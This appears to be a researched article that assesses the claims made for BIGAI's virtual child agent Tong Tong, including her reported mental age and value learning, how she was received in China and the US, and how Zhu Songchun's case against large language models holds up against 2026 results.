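BIGAI put Tong Tong at three to four years old in 2024 and at five to six from March 2025. The basis for the comparison has varied. The South China Morning Post applied the first age to her behaviour and abilities, while Yan reported the institute's claim that she had the "complete mindset and value system" of a child that age. The second claim is much larger, because a program could stack blocks like a four-year-old without caring about anything a four-year-old cares about.

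In May 2024, the Beijing Municipal Government attributed her claimed age to a "General Artificial Intelligence Rating Standard" and the Tong test. Zhu's abstract for his 2025 ICLR talk also cites the Tong test and still gives her age as three to four, though BIGAI announced the higher age that March. He may have written the abstract before the announcement. Neither source includes a score, a test item or a comparison group of children.

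It can be reasonable to report a test result as an age, but only if the testers have also tested children. Suppose a test has ten tasks and four-year-olds pass six on average. A program that passes six has a "mental age" of four on that test. But it might have passed every task about tidying and counting and failed every one about other people's feelings, which would make it very unlike a four-year-old. If its designers had seen the tasks beforehand, the result would be even less informative.

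In *General Testing*, BIGAI describes the right tests for the claims about Tong Tong. Some have agents and children do the same tasks, such as tidying a room, and relate the results to the age bands of three to four and five to six. Autonomy tests require an agent to define its own tasks at home, and value tests check whether its values stay stable when circumstances change. The rankings shown with these tests cover models from other developers and a single human baseline, but not Tong Tong.

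*TongTest*, a book by Zhu, Peng and two colleagues, is the fullest treatment of the test. Its publisher lists chapters on evaluation, testing platforms and the "TongAI framework" as a path to AGI, but mentions no results for Tong Tong. No outside group has published a test of her, which is unsurprising because outsiders can't get access to her.

BIGAI built Tong Tong, wrote the test, set the standard for each age and announced the result. Developers often test their own systems, and BIGAI may well have careful records. But other researchers can usually check a language model's score by running the model themselves, while they have to take Tong Tong's score and what it means on trust. Her reported age is therefore best read as the institute's own assessment.

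### Can a machine learn a person's values?

Some evidence for BIGAI's approach comes from experiments on other systems. The most relevant was reported in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, July 2022), which Peng and colleagues cite as an example of adjusting an agent's values through feedback. The experiment tested whether robots could work out what a person wanted from a few yes-or-no answers. Zhu was a co-author, and most of the team worked at UCLA.

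The 135 participants played a browser game in which three simulated robot scouts had to cross a dangerous map. The scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect gold. The experimenters told each player how much these four goals mattered, as percentages adding up to 100, and the scouts had to infer the percentages. In each round, every scout proposed a move, and the player accepted or rejected it.

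If a scout proposes a long detour to collect gold and the player says no, the scouts infer that time probably matters more than gold. They also assume that the player is trying to teach them, so they consider why the player gave this set of answers to the round's three proposals instead of one of the other seven possible sets. An average game had about 18 rounds of feedback, so the scouts had to learn from roughly 54 answers, which is very little data for machine learning.

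Yuan and colleagues divided the players into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also saw a brief explanation of each, and the third saw a full explanation of each proposal's benefits and drawbacks. The researchers then compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings. The correlation was 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, this means the scouts put about 60, 70 and 75 per cent of pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

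Explanations clearly helped the scouts learn, although the difference between brief and full ones was not significant. Full explanations helped the players understand what the scouts believed, but didn't make the players trust them more, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination anyway.

The experiment supports one step in BIGAI's account of values, which is that an agent can adjust how much weight it gives different goals after limited contact with a person. The success was modest, since even the best group's scouts got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. The researchers also supplied the four goals in advance, so the scouts only had to find the weights and could not have discovered that a player cared about something else, such as the scouts' safety. The weights were not the players' own either, because the experimenters had assigned them.

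Tong Tong took no part in the experiment, and BIGAI has not shown that she uses this method. If she does, she could plausibly learn that one family cares more about tidiness than another.

### Learning from a small sample

On 9 May 2024, the joint laboratory of BIGAI and Peking University announced that a system from Zhu's team had learned from a "small sample" and outscored people with high IQs on an intelligence test. This result is more relevant to the "small data" half of Zhu's slogan than to the "big task" half. Intelligence tests typically consist of set puzzles with right answers, so a program can score very well without having to decide what is worth doing.

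How impressive such a result is also depends on what the designers built in. A program that already has concepts such as shape, number and rotation needs only a few examples to find the rule in a visual puzzle, because it has few possible rules to choose from. Building in concepts is legitimate, since children also start with some built-in structure, but a person who writes down the right concepts for a puzzle has done part of the learning for the program. Doing the same for an entire household would be far harder. A comparable test for Tong Tong would be whether she can watch someone use an unfamiliar appliance two or three times and then use it herself in a different kitchen.

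## How was Tong Tong received, and how has Zhu's case against language models fared?

Chinese officials honoured Tong Tong within months of her first showing. Politicians and policy researchers in the United States were more interested in her maker than in her. Zhu has kept arguing that large language models cannot lead to AGI, but their progress in 2026 has made parts of his argument much harder to defend.

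### Honours and doubts in China

BIGAI demonstrated Tong Tong live at the 2024 Zhongguancun Forum, which chose her as one of its ten most significant scientific and technological achievements. In announcing this, the Beijing Municipal Government quoted Zhu's claim that she can "grasp your intentions" and offer help when people are busy. It also raised the prospect of "millions" of such digital people working across many industries. It did not explain how the forum chose the achievements.

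Beijing's annual government work report also mentioned her. BIGAI gives the year as 2024 in one part of its brochure and 2025 in another, perhaps because a report delivered in January 2025 would look back on 2024. In May 2024 a museum of Chinese scientists included Zhu in an exhibition called "Backbone of the Republic", and in 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council named him a National Model Worker. This recognition shows that the state values the project, but it is weak evidence about what Tong Tong can do, especially as the city government that praised her also helps to fund BIGAI.

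Zhu sought political support for AGI before he had Tong Tong to show. In 2023 he proposed to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body of which he is a member, that China should give AGI the status that "two bombs, one satellite" once had. According to CGTN's *Artificial general intelligence representative of new quality productive forces* (2024), he told reporters at the body's March 2024 meeting that agents like the AGI "child" would one day help with housework, care for the elderly and keep people company. He called AGI the "commanding heights" of global competition in science and technology.

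The business press has been more divided. Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary published in May, argued that the "brute-force era" of AI was "hitting a wall" and that a new approach could give China its next period of growth. It praised BIGAI's CUV framework and a Shanghai incubator that BIGAI had co-founded for start-ups of the "post-language-model era", though one of those start-ups, Infiniflow, makes RAGFlow, which finds documents for language models to draw on.

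Two months later, the Tencent Technology reporter Xiaojing (晓静, 2026) was more reserved. In *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被"马斯克信仰"带偏* ("Zhu Songchun: China's AI industry should not let 'Musk faith' lead it astray"), Xiaojing wrote that Tong Tong's age of five to six came from the team's own way of measuring and applied to only some of her abilities. Xiaojing also asked whether Zhu's approach was far-sighted or an unproven academic bet, given that Tong Tong had not yet become a self-sustaining business. The question is fair, but sales would be a poor way to answer it, because a leak detector could sell well without showing whether a machine can have values.

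### The two features in *Science*

Chinese accounts often cite two articles in the journal *Science* as independent recognition. The first, "AI gets a mind of its own", appeared on 28 March 2025. BIGAI reprinted it in Chinese and English under a headline about *Science* reporting a Chinese breakthrough. The Chinese version, but not the English, ends with a note that the article was supported by BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, both of which Zhu heads. *Science* also publishes sponsored features, and this looks like one. Its facts may all be correct, but its praise shouldn't count as independent recognition.

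The feature opens with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a chatbot trained for under $6 million, and calls this welcome news for Zhu. The release did support his long-held view that progress doesn't always require the largest budget. But DeepSeek's chatbot is itself a large language model, so its success gave no reason to think that AGI needs a different kind of system.

The second feature, "Civilization in the making", followed on 4 September 2025. Peking University's institute in Wuhan, where Zhu is chief scientist, reprinted it as the journal's reporting, with no note about support. The feature quotes only Zhu and Peng Lu, a social scientist whose team works with Zhu's. According to the feature, BIGAI's virtual child had advanced from the level of a three-year-old in 2024 to a "more self-assured" six-year-old in 2025, and could negotiate for better outcomes. It describes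 no test of these claims, and in 2026 BIGAI still put her at five to six.

Most of the article is about a larger project, the Large Social Simulator, which the Wuhan institute launched with BIGAI and other partners in October 2024. It uses anonymised real data to model Optics Valley, a high-tech district of Wuhan with 1.18 million people. Its agents represent citizens, companies, schools and government bodies, and each has its own version of C, U and V. Zhu wants to progress from small communities to cities and then civilisations, so that social scientists can repeat experiments that would be impossible with real populations.

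It is hard to know whether real people would respond the way simulated people do, even though experiments are easy to repeat in a simulation. The feature includes no comparison of the two, such as predicted and actual ridership on a new bus route.

In its brochure, BIGAI lists both features as recognition of its work, along with a long September 2025 *Guardian* article and an American think tank's report on the simulator. The think tank is probably CSET, the Georgetown research group. If so, the recognition was rather wary. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by CSET, describes AI that learns from its surroundings after being given the Communist Party's "pre-defined values", and says DeepSeek's success made people who follow AI pay closer attention to China's research.

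### How the story changed in the retelling

Many English-language accounts of Tong Tong derive from the South China Morning Post's story about the January 2024 exhibition, and some added mistakes. DailyAI's headline wrongly called her a "robot toddler", and its article lists "emotion" as one of the five abilities in the Tong test, which makes the test seem to measure feelings. The actual ability is motor skill, so somebody probably misread "motion". DailyAI also states as fact that Tong Tong has a range of emotions, whereas the Post was quoting BIGAI.

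A year later, in *DeepSeek Creates Tong Tong*, a post on a City University of New York blog, Tony wrongly credited her to DeepSeek, which makes language models, the kind of system she is supposed to improve on. The mistake is understandable, since the *Science* feature he was sharing begins with DeepSeek and only then turns to Zhu. Tony called the feature an important step forward for general AI and copied out the English text, which doesn't mention BIGAI's support, so his readers had no reason to suspect that it wasn't ordinary journalism.

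### What interested Washington

CSET's researchers published their study of BIGAI in May 2023, eight months before the exhibition, so they were judging the institute and its plans. They found the project credible because of Zhu's earlier research, his professional network and his openness to different methods. He had recruited about 30 leading scientists trained at American and British universities, some of them under US government programmes. In its summary of the study, CSET adds that BIGAI has premises for a staff of 1,000, and that Zhu rejects large language models as "methodologically misguided and economically infeasible". These are good reasons to take BIGAI seriously as a laboratory, but they don't show whether the agent it later built works as described.

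In January 2024, just before the exhibition, Republican leaders of two House committees opened an inquiry into federal grants for Zhu's research at UCLA. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C, China Select Committees Launch Inquiry into Taxpayer Funding Streams* relies on a *Newsweek* investigation, which put grants for projects he led at $30 million or more. These included $1.2 million that the Office of Naval Research awarded in 2021, the year after he left for China. The committees objected that funding had continued while Zhu set up a parallel institute near Wuhan, took a post at a Beijing university with military links and joined a Chinese talent programme. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the Republican chairs accusing the agencies of having "ignored several concerning signs".

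McKenzie (2024), in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist*, reports that the National Science Foundation said it had learned of the risks only near the end of Zhu's funding. The Department of Defense pointed out that international collaboration has benefits and that the grants had involved many researchers. The $30 million funded whole projects over much of Zhu's career and did not go to him personally. The inquiry was about disclosure and oversight, and its outcome would not affect Tong Tong's capabilities.

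The committees also quoted Zhu as comparing the AI race to the race for the atomic bomb. This sounds very like the "two bombs, one satellite" comparison he had used in Beijing to ask for more support, and it became a reason in Washington to cut off funding.

### Zhu's case against language models

Zhu's best-known argument compares a parrot, which can repeat many words, with a crow, which can achieve its own goals in the real world. A crow that drops a nut onto a road has to want the food, know that a hard surface will crack the shell, and connect the two. Zhu thinks a language model is like the parrot because it has learned which words tend to follow which, but wants nothing and doesn't understand what the words refer to.

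The comparison combines two criticisms of language models, that they only imitate and that they have no goals of their own. One could be true without the other. For example, a system could reason far beyond anything it had read and still do nothing until someone gave it a task.

Zhu has also compared the progress of China's language models to climbing Mount Everest to reach the moon. A climber gets a little closer with every step but will never arrive. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, quote his reasons: the models are impossible to interpret, may leak data, have no cognitive architecture, and lack causal and mathematical reasoning. In making the comparison, however, Zhu assumes what he needs to show, which is that further progress on language models can't reach the goal.

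Zhu repeated his case in July 2026, when he returned to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai after seven years away. In his interview with Xiaojing, he said that making models bigger would not produce general intelligence, and compared it to giving a student piles of exam papers in advance. He accepted that language models are useful for conversation, writing and programming, but said that usefulness and general intelligence are separate questions. He also said that "agents" built on them still had to overcome problems with accuracy, long-term planning and checking their own results before they could do real work.

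The other half of his case is political. At Peking University's New Year Forum in January 2025, he told the Chinese news outlet Economic View that the competition over AGI is also a struggle to control the narrative. He argued that Americans present big data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't overcome, and that investors believe them and move their money to the United States, which widens the gap between it and other countries. He therefore thinks China should stop copying and follow the principle "you do you, and I'll do me".

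By the 2026 conference, BIGAI's director was describing the AI boom as a "trio" performed by Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington. He predicted that the bubble would burst but that America would keep the data centres, power supply and talent it had paid for, as it kept its fibre-optic cables after the dot-com crash. He also criticised "Musk faith", investors' readiness to believe grand promises from technology leaders, and said that 80 per cent of Elon Musk's promises had not come true.

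This is partly true. A belief that only the richest companies can compete helps those companies raise money, and technology shares had fallen sharply in the weeks before he spoke. But share prices can collapse even when the technology works, as happened with the internet, and the motives of the people promoting an idea do not settle whether it is true. If they did, BIGAI's claims would be equally suspect, since Zhu openly wants to build a "Chinese narrative" of AGI and relies on state support to do it.

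One of Zhu's own examples also weakens his case against language models. He said that in June 2026 the US government had made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. He took this as proof that countries need their own AI, but a government would have little reason to withhold models that merely parrot text.

### Who shares his doubts?

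Hannas and colleagues found that many leading Chinese researchers share Zhu's doubt that language models are enough. Most of them want to add something to the models, whereas Zhu takes the more radical view that the models are a dead end. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thinks that AI must be "embodied in the world" to reach human level, but also that there is still a long way to go in making models larger. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine statistical models with embodiment and brain-inspired designs. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, would combine such models with explicit knowledge of the physical world.

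The same phrase appeared in the West in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end". *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), from NYU's Courant Institute, summarises his argument that developers should turn to designs that better understand and reason about the physical world. This is close to Zhu's criticism, and Caixin's commentator cites LeCun in support of BIGAI. But LeCun was not recommending value functions or the CUV framework. People who agree that language models will fail can still disagree about what should replace them, so BIGAI has to argue for its own design separately.

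### How the argument stands in late 2026

Zhu's claim that language models can't reason mathematically has aged worst. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). That proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

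These results also count heavily against Zhu's comparison of language models to parrots. Nobody had written down a proof of either result, so the models could not have been repeating one. They probably did recombine methods from human papers, as a defender of Zhu could point out, but human mathematicians do that too. If recombination can settle a question that experts had left open for 80 years, calling it imitation no longer tells us much about what the system can't do.

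Zhu's doubts about long-term planning look weaker too. Agents based on language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a task can involve finding a fault, forming a theory about it, writing a repair, and trying something else when the repair fails. An agent that writes a small test program to locate a fault is doing much what Tong Tong did when she fetched a stool to reach the picture.

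People set the main task in both cases, by telling the software agent what to build and by choosing the conjectures. So neither achievement refutes Zhu's second criticism, that language models have no goals of their own. The best evidence on that is still ValuePlanner, in which GPT-4.1 proposed sensible tasks once it had a list of values. This suggests that developers may be able to fill the gap by giving a model values, in which case it is not a fixed limit of language models. Filling it may not be desirable, though, because an assistant that waits for instructions is easier to control.

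Zhu's case is stronger on open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks without them. Mathematics and programming are unusually easy to check, because a proof is either valid or invalid and a program can be run. Developers can let a model make thousands of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. There is no such test for whether somebody comforted a crying baby well or tidied a room the way its owner would have liked, and these are the tasks BIGAI says matter most.

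The same difference affects his complaint that language models are impossible to interpret. Mathematicians can trust a checked proof without understanding the network that found it, but a family with a robot in the kitchen can't check each action in advance, so knowing what the machine values would be much more useful to them.

But Kapoor and colleagues agree with Zhu only in part. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also describe the gap as a matter of degree, while Zhu claims that language models can't cross it. At the 2026 conference he called social intelligence, which includes guessing intentions and understanding what is implied, the last barrier to AGI, and compared every current model's performance on it to a blank exam paper. BIGAI's own seating test contradicts him, since models given a full description of the room scored close to people. The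 household tests support his claims about the physical world, though only for models from 2025.

Zhu's claim that adding parameters, data and computing power will never be enough to reach AGI is difficult to test, because the leading companies don't rely on size alone. Xiaojing notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also expect gains from better architectures, stronger reasoning and combining text with other kinds of input. If one of them reaches AGI that way, Zhu could correctly say that size alone didn't do it, but he would have been wrong about the larger point, because the system would have a language model at its centre.
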